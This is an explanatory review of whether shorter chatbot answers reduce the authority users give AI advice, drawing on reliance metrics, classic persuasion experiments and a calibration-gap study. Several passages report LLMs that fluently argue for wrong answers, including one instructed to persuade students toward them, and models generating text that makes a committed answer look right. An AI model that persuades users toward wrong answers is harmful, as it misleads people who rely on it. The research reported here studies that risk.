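# Does limiting the length of AI answers reduce the authority users give to AI advice?

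## What it means to give authority to AI advice, and how it is measured

Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to answer questions at length. If a user asks whether to rinse raw chicken before cooking it, one sentence would be enough to say no. The usual reply runs to several paragraphs that name the bacteria that live on poultry, explain how splashing water spreads them, give a safe internal temperature and mention what food-safety agencies advise. The recommendation is the same either way, but the longer answer may make the chatbot seem more knowledgeable, make the reader more confident in the advice, or make the reader less likely to look the matter up.

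Taking length as a sign of knowledge does little harm when the advice is good. But an LLM can write equally fluent paragraphs in support of a wrong answer, and if the extra length makes people trust that answer more, shorter answers would be a simple remedy. Researchers have tested versions of this remedy, with conflicting results.

### Ratings, beliefs and behaviour

The authority of AI advice is the weight a user gives it, whether or not it deserves that weight. Philosophers usually define authority more strictly. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses a definition in which a source is an authority for someone only if it is much better placed to know and the person rightly believes so. Lange also separates two ways of deferring. The AI's verdict can replace the user's own reasons, or it can join them as one more reason to weigh. Someone who remembers that a good cookbook recommends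 rinsing an ingredient, but stops considering this as soon as the chatbot answers, is deferring in the first way. Experimenters can rarely observe this replacement directly, so they measure authority by what people say about the AI, what they believe afterwards and what they do.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Trust is an attitude toward the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. One short scale asks users to rate their confidence in the assistant, its reliability, and whether they can trust it. Perceived expertise, meaning how knowledgeable or competent the AI seems, is rated separately, and answer length could plausibly change it without changing trust. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents, depending on the subject, trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information on matters such as elections, health and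 law. Those figures don't show how many of these respondents would notice an error such as a wrong polling date.

To measure a change in belief, researchers need to record the belief before and after the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The students then discussed five of the questions with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. Confidence ratings can show a large change in belief even when the answer stays the same, as when a student drops from 90% sure to 55% sure.

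Reliance is the behaviour of adopting the AI's answer as one's own. The crudest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer, then show them the advice and count how often they switch. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found designs with two or more steps of this kind in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. For numerical estimates, a finer measure is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the advice. If a user guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, reads 40,000 in the chatbot's reply and settles on 30,000,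 the weight of advice is 0.5.

Checking advice is also behaviour, and transcripts of real conversations record some of it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an LLM to classify what users wrote next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The other replies did neither, but some of those users may have doubted the answer privately or checked it elsewhere, which a transcript would not show.

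Results on one of these measures can differ from results on the others. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group of students had an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. At the end, they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, and averaged 2.5 out of 7. Yet 61% of them had adopted its answer on the fifth question. Chance switching alone would have produced about 40%, because these were questions on which the students had been least confident.

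A study of 26 NASA researchers also found lower trust without a clear change in reliance. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) tested an interface that broke an LLM's answers into separate claims and matched each with evidence from the source papers. Trust in the LLM was 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 for an ordinary interface. The researchers kept about as much of an LLM-written draft with the new interface as with the ordinary one (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means no edits), and their confidence in the final text did not change significantly either. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied on AI more than on human experts even though they trusted the experts more, partly because approaching an expert is socially harder.

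Trust and reliance are related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in following unexplained. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, found much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust and switching to the AI's answer, but they compared averages at each level of trust, which smooths out most of the differences between individual decisions. A drop in a trust score is a reason to expect some drop in reliance, but it is little help in predicting which answers people will stop accepting.

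### Overreliance in a hundred answers

Overreliance is adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong. As a rate, it is the probability that the user accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong:

$$\text{overreliance} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The rate's denominator includes only wrong answers, so the rate does not rise merely because the chatbot makes more mistakes. Appropriate reliance means both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, and a user can do well on one and badly on the other.

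Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of them correctly. A user who reads its long answers accepts 60 of the correct ones and 24 of the 30 wrong ones, so overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 24/30, or 80%. When the chatbot switches to short answers with the same accuracy, the user trusts it less and accepts 72 answers instead of 84. Whether overreliance falls depends on whether any of the 12 answers the user stopped accepting were wrong.

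| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Overreliance | Good advice rejected | User ends up correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 60 | 24 | 80% | 14% | 66 |
| Short: user drops only wrong answers | 60 | 12 | 40% | 14% | 78 |
| Short: user drops only right answers | 48 | 24 | 80% | 31% | 54 |
| Short: user drops six of each | 54 | 18 | 60% | 23% | 66 |

With short answers, a trust questionnaire or a count of total acceptances could show the same decline in all three cases. A researcher can tell the cases apart only by scoring right and wrong answers separately. If the user stops accepting six right answers and six wrong ones, overreliance falls by 20 percentage points, but the user is correct as often as before. That might still be an improvement if errors do more harm than missed advice, as with a drug dose.

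Srinivasan and Thomason found something like the mixed case among medical doctors, whose lower trust in an AI came with both less overreliance and more rejection of good advice. The doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, and could then revise their own. In cases where they initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The study did not manipulate trust, so these figures do not show what would happen if a designer lowered it on purpose.

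Jones and colleagues give a starker example from an experiment in which some participants talked with the LLM and others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. Among participants who had first disagreed with the AI and never learned the correct answers, those who had a conversation switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Those who saw the hint switched 25% and 32% of the time, respectively. Overreliance was 16 points lower with the hint, but acceptance of correct advice was 56 points lower. The comparison was exploratory, and it doesn't isolate the effect of length because a hint also lacks the back-and-forth of a conversation. It is still a good reason to distrust any result that reports only overreliance.

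Published rates also differ in their denominators. Srinivasan and Thomason calculate how often users switched to the AI's answer out of the cases where they first disagreed and the AI was wrong. The formula in Raees and Papangelis divides by all cases of initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right. If a user first disagrees with ten right answers and ten wrong ones, then switches to five of the wrong ones, the first method yields 50% and the second 25%.

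*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes two other measures. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Combined scores need the most care because, when an AI is right more often than not, people who follow it more will score better overall without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

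### Ways to shorten an answer

A length limit is any measure that shortens the answer. The simplest is an instruction to be brief, which a user can type or a developer can put in the system prompt, the standing instructions that apply before a conversation starts. How short the answer becomes and what it leaves out then depend on the model. A word cap sets a maximum length. For example, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* asked ChatGPT to explain, "In less than 50 words", why a review was genuine or deceptive. The model may not follow a cap set in a prompt, so a careful study reports the actual length of the answers as well as the requested length.

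Developers can also train a model to answer briefly by default, which affects every user, including those who never asked for brevity. Or a designer can keep the answer and drop the explanation, the text that gives reasons for the answer. For the chicken question, that leaves "no, cook it as it is". An instruction to be brief might instead drop the cooking temperature but keep the point about splashing water, so the reader can still evaluate the reasoning.

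### What changes along with length

Length is hard to study because it almost never changes alone. A shorter answer usually makes fewer claims. For example, a 300-word answer might contain 12 checkable statements and a 50-word version four. The short version then has a third as many claims but twice the claim density, with eight checkable statements per 100 words instead of four. If the short version persuades less, an experimenter cannot yet tell whether the difference is due to the number of words or the claims.

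Shorter answers also leave out reasons, which could lower or raise the authority people give the advice. People may find an answer with fewer reasons less convincing, but they also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. For example, a cook who sees an absurd temperature in the fourth paragraph of an answer has grounds to doubt the first paragraph, but would not have that clue with a one-sentence answer.

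People who shorten prose often cut the caveats first. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people read statements without markers of uncertainty as confident, so an answer stripped of "usually" and "I'm not certain" might carry more authority than the longer original. The evidence from real conversations is consistent with this but weak. Biswas and Lin found that after answers with hedges, users were about 10% more likely to check the answer relative to accepting it, with word count held constant. The association is small, and they did not assign the hedges at random.

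The same conversations suggest that shortening answers may often remove appeals to authority rather than evidence. About 31.9% of answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, though this figure comes from word matching and is probably too high. Only 1.33% contained a web address the reader could follow.

The time users take before deciding may also affect how much they rely on advice. When Srinivasan and Thomason added explanations of three or four sentences, they also made users wait 15 seconds before deciding, to encourage them to read, so the effect of the text can't be separated from that of the delay. In a separate experiment, they added no text, only a ten-second wait after the advice whenever a user's trust was above 8 out of 10, and overreliance fell. If a pause alone can reduce overreliance, a short answer that people read and act on in two seconds could increase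 it, even though it contains less to persuade them.

Comparisons between AI and human advisers also make it hard to isolate the effect of length. In the final experiment by Jones and colleagues, LLM advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The LLM's messages were also about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters compared with 56. Length may explain some of the LLM's advantage or none of it, because the LLM probably also knew more about the questions.

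It is harder to define what accepting an answer means when the answer is longer. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people can adopt some parts of an LLM's text and reject others. This is far easier to do with a four-paragraph reply than with a single sentence. Comparisons are clearest when the long and short versions end in the same definite recommendation, so that accepting it means the same thing in both.

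An experimenter can control for some of these differences by keeping every claim and caveat and varying only the wording around them, or by showing the advice for the same time in each condition. Each control has a drawback. For example, padding an answer without adding a claim makes it worse to read, which introduces another difference between the versions. A finding of no effect is also as hard to interpret as a finding of some effect, because removing reasons may lower reliance while removing caveats raises it, and the two effects can cancel out.

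## Persuasion experiments on the number of arguments, before chatbots

Decades before LLMs existed, social psychologists tested whether longer messages are more persuasive. In a typical experiment, students read a case for some policy, and the researchers varied how many reasons it gave and how good those reasons were. The results suggest that an extra paragraph can persuade some readers but put others off.

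### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, where "elaboration" means thinking carefully about a message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, the reader examines the arguments and accepts the conclusion if they hold up. On the peripheral route, the reader relies on a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. People take the central route only if they are motivated and able to. A taxpayer who cares about a tax reform but can't follow the economics may go by who recommends it. The routes are two ends of a continuum, so most readers do some of each.

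Chaiken (1980) developed a similar account, the heuristic-systematic model, in which readers who don't study the content apply rules of thumb learned from experience. One such rule is that length implies strength. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) suggest in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* that people learn this rule because strong cases have tended to come with longer, more detailed arguments. The rule is reasonable as long as detail is hard to produce without knowledge.

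The number of arguments can matter on either route. A careless reader may be persuaded just by how many there are. A careful reader has more to think about, so extra arguments help the writer only if they are good.

### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo tried to separate these two effects in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). A Japanese summary of the experiment, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), gives the design. The researchers randomly assigned 168 students to eight groups of about 21. Each student read either three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for making students pass an exam before graduating. Some students read that the exam would start the next year, and so might affect them, while others read that it would start in ten years. All the students then rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good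 to bad and wise to foolish, and listed their thoughts.

When the exam was ten years away, nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. When it was a year away, quality mattered. Nine strong arguments persuaded students more than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones did. Students who were paying attention apparently found more to object to in the longer list of weak arguments.

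The finding about argument quality has held up well. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) notes that many later studies reused the Petty and Cacioppo materials and confirmed that involved readers respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. The finding about the number of arguments has less support. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports an experiment that again compared nine arguments with three, this time of moderate quality, and made some students feel involved by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor its combination with involvement had a significant effect. Mentioning a final exam may have made all the students read carefully, leaving no careless readers to test.

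Chaiken's results also don't fully fit the 1984 result. Involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, but the number made no difference to uninvolved readers, who responded to whether the writer was likable. Going by the 1984 result, uninvolved readers should have been the ones influenced by the number of arguments. Perhaps they use whichever cue is easiest, which in this case was likability.

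The advice to give unmotivated audiences many arguments rests on a classic study that has "hardly been replicated", according to *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a Radboud University project that began in June 2026. The description fits the 1984 experiment. The researchers plan two exact replications, two looser ones and a meta-analysis by 2029.

### The same arguments in more words

Nine arguments differ from three in content as well as length. Wood and her colleagues came closer to varying length alone. They gave 120 students a transcript in which a biology graduate student made three arguments against preserving the environment. The long versions of the arguments averaged about 160 words each and the short versions 71 to 83. Both contained essentially the same information, but the long versions had more detail. Beforehand, the students had listed facts they believed about environmental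 preservation and things they had done about it. The researchers used the length of each list to estimate how much knowledge and experience the student could draw on.

The table averages the published results for strong and weak arguments. Both scales run from 1 to 15, and a higher opinion score means the student moved further toward the speaker's position. The average before reading was 2.18.

| What the student could recall | Opinion after long version | Opinion after short version | Speaker's expertise, long | Speaker's expertise, short |
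|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.39 | 3.90 | 9.51 | 9.55 |
| A moderate amount | 4.06 | 3.86 | 9.95 | 9.43 |
| A lot | 3.47 | 3.36 | 10.40 | 8.19 |

Length changed the opinions of the students who knew least and had almost no effect on the opinions of the others. On average, the students rated the speaker as more expert when he spoke at length. But the students who knew least rated his expertise the same either way, while those who knew most rated it higher after the long version and were no more persuaded by it.

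Each published average came from 8 to 14 students, so this pattern could be partly chance. The overall test of whether length had different effects in the three groups was not significant, and the expertise effect was barely significant. Still, the pattern is a reason not to judge a length limit by ratings of the adviser. A limit could make a chatbot look less expert to people who would not have deferred to it anyway, while leaving the rating unchanged among people who had been deferring to it.

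### A reason with nothing in it

If people respond to the form of an explanation, an empty one should also persuade them. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) tested this at a university photocopier. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first, giving either no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

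| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 agreed | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake and pay attention to the content when compliance takes effort.

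These percentages come from very few people. The effect of the empty reason amounts to 14 people agreeing instead of 9. The advantage of a real reason for a large favour was not statistically significant, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) repeated the photocopier request in three studies and did not reproduce the original pattern. People complied less when the reason was something the asker could control, such as not wanting to wait, so they seem to have been listening even to small requests. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the original study and found recent ones that mention no doubts about it.

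Letting a stranger use a photocopier is also very different from believing what the stranger says. The experiment only weakly supports the idea that merely including an explanation makes users rely more on an AI's advice.

### When more material weakens the case

Extra material can also reduce influence. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) described a "dilution effect", in which irrelevant information weakens the effect of relevant information on a judgment. Their participants made less extreme predictions about how a person would behave when they had uninformative facts in addition to an informative one.

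Probability theory gives no reason for this. Suppose someone thinks a claim is as likely true as false, then learns a fact that is four times as likely if the claim is true. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. An irrelevant fact is equally likely either way, so it multiplies the odds by 1:

$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{1} = \frac{4}{1}$$

The answer should stay at 80%, but someone who shows dilution might say 70%. This can happen if they average the evidence instead of adding it up. If a strong reason is worth 9 points and a weak one 3, including the weak reason raises the total to 12 but lowers the average to 6.

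Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces it partly to people's assumption, in everyday conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that the extra facts in the original experiments made the person seem less typical of the category on which the prediction depended. Changing how typical the extra facts are can remove or reverse the effect, so irrelevant detail does not always weaken a judgment.

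In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia studied lists of reasons that government agencies and a non-profit had written to persuade people to quit smoking, vote or exercise. The lists mixed strong reasons with mildly strong ones, and in four studies the milder reasons made the lists less persuasive.

Even good arguments can backfire if there are so many that the writer seems to be selling something. In an experiment in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023), 369 participants saw a social media post recommending a brand of iced coffee. The person posting seemed both more expert and more biased when the post gave nine arguments instead of three. Participants who saw nine rated the coffee slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In a second experiment, ten positive restaurant reviews from one person did no better than a single review, though the reviewer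 again seemed more expert and more biased. Catapano concludes that the two impressions cancel out, which is plausible, but she measured them and did not vary them separately.

### What this predicts for AI advice

For AI advice, the effect of a length limit should depend on whether the user weighs the reasons and on what the limit removes.

| The user | What the limit removes | Expected effect on authority |
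|---|---|---|
| Goes by length | Words or reasons of any quality | Falls |
| Weighs the reasons | Words, with every reason kept | Little change in belief, though the AI may seem less expert |
| Weighs the reasons | Convincing reasons | Falls |
| Weighs the reasons | Weak or irrelevant reasons | Rises |
| Suspects a sales pitch | Reasons beyond what seems normal | Rises, or stays the same if the AI also seems less expert |

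A length limit should reduce overreliance among users who judge answers by their length, but it should also make them less likely to accept correct advice, because it shortens both right and wrong answers.

A length limit could hurt users who weigh a chatbot's reasons, because it may cut the bad reason that would have shown them an answer was wrong. If the chatbot's reasons are noticeably worse for wrong answers than for right ones, shortening both kinds of answer could lead these users to accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones. If its reasons are equally convincing in both cases, the limit should lead them to accept fewer of both.

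These predictions can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. If short answers persuade less, one can say that users were relying on length, and if they persuade more, that the missing reasons were weak. An experiment tests the predictions only if, before seeing the result, the researchers measure what users know and how convincing each reason is.

### Printed messages and chatbots

The readers in these experiments hadn't asked for the message, and it often argued for something they opposed. Chatbot users want an answer to their question, so they might read it carefully and be little affected by its length. But people often ask because they don't know much about the subject, and in the two-route account, readers who care but cannot judge the arguments still have to rely on cues. Such users resemble the students who could recall least in the experiment by Wood and her colleagues,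 the only group whose opinions clearly changed with the length of the message. Length could therefore matter even when the stakes are high, as when a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together.

A person who gives nine arguments has had to think of them, so the number is some evidence of what that person knows. A chatbot can produce nine as easily as three. Users who have noticed this may have stopped treating length as a sign of knowledge, but experiments with human sources can't show whether they have. In Catapano's third experiment, 84% of participants expected a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, and a second review made the reviewer seem more biased. People who are used to long replies from chatbots may not find nine reasons unusual, so they may be slower to suspect a chatbot of over-arguing.

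Padding might weaken a chatbot's argument more than a leaflet's. If dilution occurs partly because people assume that everything they are told is relevant, that assumption should be strongest when they read a reply to their own question.

The experiments are least informative about wrong advice. A proposal for a graduation exam is not correct or incorrect as a drug dose is, so nobody could calculate an overreliance rate from the students' opinions. The arguments were also called "strong" only because they had done well with readers in a pretest. An LLM defending a wrong answer may be able to supply nine such arguments, and then even an attentive reader would find the longer answer more convincing.

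## Three lengths of explanation and users' confidence in the answer

Testing whether length makes people believe wrong answers requires questions with known answers. In the most direct test of this kind, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues showed people an AI model's answers with explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answers were right, but no better at telling which ones were. Lead author Mark Steyvers, a professor of cognitive sciences at UC Irvine, described a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

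### Judging an answer by its explanation

GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an early Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of school and university subjects. GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. Each participant saw 40 questions with one model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants with multiple-choice questions then chose an answer themselves. Those with trivia questions gave only the estimate, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

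The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so on a multiple-choice question its confidence in an option can be measured by the probability it gives that option's letter. If B is the most likely option with a probability of 0.45, the model will answer B with a confidence of only 0.45. Users normally see only the explanation, which may still sound certain.

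In Experiment 1, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. Experiment 2 had 179 participants and nine styles of explanation, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The prompt set no length for long explanations and specified as few words as possible for short ones. The third length gave only the answer and the stated certainty, with no reasons. Every participant saw all nine styles, each on different questions.

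| Model | Participants in Experiment 2 | Long (median words) | Short | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM2 | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The task is to identify what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards, and the answer is their velocity. In its long "sure" explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that carts stuck together must move at the same velocity, mentioned the conservation of momentum, and added that their different masses give them different momentum and kinetic energy. In the short explanation, it gave one reason, that velocity is conserved in collisions. In the bare answer, it wrote only one sentence, saying it was sure the answer was A.

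### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

People's confidence can be wrong in two ways. It can be too high or too low on average, or it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the first with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted the answers into bins by confidence, then compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

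$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a user rates ten answers. The user gives five of them a 90% chance of being right, and three are. The user gives the other five a 70% chance, and two are right. Confidence is 30 points too high in both bins:

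$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.9-0.6| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.7-0.4| = 0.30$$

For discrimination, they used the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

$C_i$ is the confidence in a right answer, $C_j$ is the confidence in a wrong one, and $I$ is 1 if $C_i$ is higher and 0 if not. By convention, a tie counts as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The user in the example has five right answers and five wrong ones, which make 25 pairs. The right answer is rated higher in 9 pairs, tied in 12 and lower in 4, so the AUC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60.

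If the user becomes 30 points less confident in every answer, the ratings fall to 60% and 40%. The ECE drops to zero, which means the user is perfectly calibrated. But the order of the ratings hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 0.60 and the user is no better at spotting a wrong answer.

Experiment 1 found both a calibration gap and a discrimination gap. The calibration gap is the difference between the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's internal confidence and that of people's confidence. The discrimination gap is the same comparison using AUC.

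| | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The calibration gap probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence, so an unusually large share were hard. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a general sample of the trivia questions, but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who assumes that chatbots are usually right would look overconfident here even if the assumption is reasonable elsewhere. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap as easily, since the AUC doesn't depend on the average rating.

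### More confidence, no better discrimination

In Experiment 2, people were more confident after long explanations than after short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it makes none. People were also more confident after short explanations than after answers with no explanation, with a Bayes factor above 100. Both Bayes factors combine the results for all three models.

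The extra text did not help people tell wrong answers from right ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. The Bayes factor for that difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. With long explanations, people were more confident in both right and wrong answers, which is the reverse of the toy example.

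Both AUCs are lower than the 0.59 or 0.60 in Experiment 1. This is probably because the researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of the model's actual confidence, so people who trusted "I am sure" were often misled. Each participant also saw only about 13 answers at each length, which makes an individual AUC very noisy. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from longer explanations, although the averages don't show one.

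If these results carry over to ordinary use, limiting the length of a chatbot's answers should make people less confident in them without making people better at telling which ones are right.

### Stated certainty matters more than length

Certainty wording had a more consistent effect. People were less confident when the wording was "somewhat sure" than when it was "sure", and less confident still when it was "not sure". Both differences had a Bayes factor above 100 for each of the three models. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the effect, but because the same people rated all the styles, the comparison suggests that wording had the larger effect.

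The first version of the paper, *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), gives a better idea of how large the effects are. Average confidence was 0.77 for GPT-3.5's default explanations and 0.75 for PaLM2's. When the explanations said that the model was not sure, confidence fell to 0.52 and 0.48. That version tested only two lengths, with 40 participants per model in each experiment. For GPT-3.5, length made no clear difference to confidence, even though the long explanations averaged 770 characters and the short ones 227. For PaLM2, longer explanations raised confidence only when the model said it was not sure. So shortening an explanation may have a fairly small effect on confidence, and the effect seems to depend on the model. The published experiment gives firmer evidence that removing the reasons altogether lowers confidence.

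Certainty wording can also improve people's discrimination between right and wrong answers if it matches the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the two matched, such as "not sure" with low confidence. People's AUC rose to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, and their calibration improved too. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.59 for default explanations. Results were similar in another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

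*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) found a larger improvement in a different setting. In the study, 210 people rated how likely an AI helper was to be correct in an object-placement task. With generic messages, the average rating was 77.6 out of 100, and people rated correct and incorrect placements the same. With hedged messages, the average fell to 56.1, and correct placements scored 27.7 points higher than incorrect ones. But more specific descriptions without hedges already produced a difference of 16.8 points. A "self-hedged" version, the one that could be deployed in practice, lowered the average rating to 61.5 but produced a difference of only 8.8 points. Hedges can evidently make people less confident without helping them much to identify errors.

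*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed attempts to separate right answers from wrong ones using models' own confidence signals, and found AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. People who relied on default explanations scored well below that. A brief answer that keeps an accurate "I'm not sure" could therefore help a user more than a long one without it.

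### What participants answered themselves

On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with PaLM2, close to the models' own 52% and 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

These figures imply that participants accepted about 86% of the models' right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. That is a high rate of overreliance, although some people would have chosen the same wrong answer without help, and nobody had to answer before seeing the model's choice. The 82% covers every style of explanation, so it doesn't show whether people followed short answers less often than long ones. The finding about length is about people's confidence, which may have fallen too little to change many choices.

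When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at telling which answers were doubtful, but their own answers were no more accurate. They rarely knew the right answer themselves, so they usually couldn't correct the doubtful ones. Outside an experiment, people can look up an answer they doubt, and making them less confident is most useful if it prompts them to do that.

### Words or reasons?

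Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if participants read carefully and the models' reasons for wrong answers sounded as good as their reasons for right ones.

The models' instructions make this plausible. The prompt included the model's earlier answer and an instruction to explain why the model was sure or unsure of it. A model with a wrong answer therefore had to justify it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to generate text that makes the answer look right.

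The short explanations also differed from the long ones in content. In the cart question, the short "sure" explanation got the physics wrong. Momentum is conserved in a collision, but the moving cart slows down. The long version avoided this mistake and ruled out the other options, so a reader who knew some mechanics could reasonably have had more confidence in it. The "not sure" versions differed even more. The long one expressed doubt but ended up arguing for velocity, while the short one gave a reason for doubt and then named a different option as correct. If many explanations were like this, some of the apparent effect of length came from what the model wrote when it had to be brief.

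The bare answers make a cleaner comparison because they contained no reasons, so the quality of the reasons could not affect the result. But comparing short answers with bare ones tests whether people want any reason at all, rather than whether they prefer 115 words to 34.

Participants also saw both long and short explanations, so a nine-word answer might follow one of more than a hundred words and could look evasive by comparison. Users of a chatbot that always answered briefly would not see this contrast, and they might regain their confidence as they got used to short answers. An experiment could test this by giving each group explanations of only one length, preferably over several days.

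Length probably mattered more because the participants lacked knowledge of the topics, as it seems to have done for the least knowledgeable students in the experiment by Wood and her colleagues. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% with people who rated it lower, and found no clear difference in how well they judged the answers (discrimination AUCs of 0.60 and 0.58). This comparison is weak evidence about real experts, and it doesn't measure how much length swayed people.

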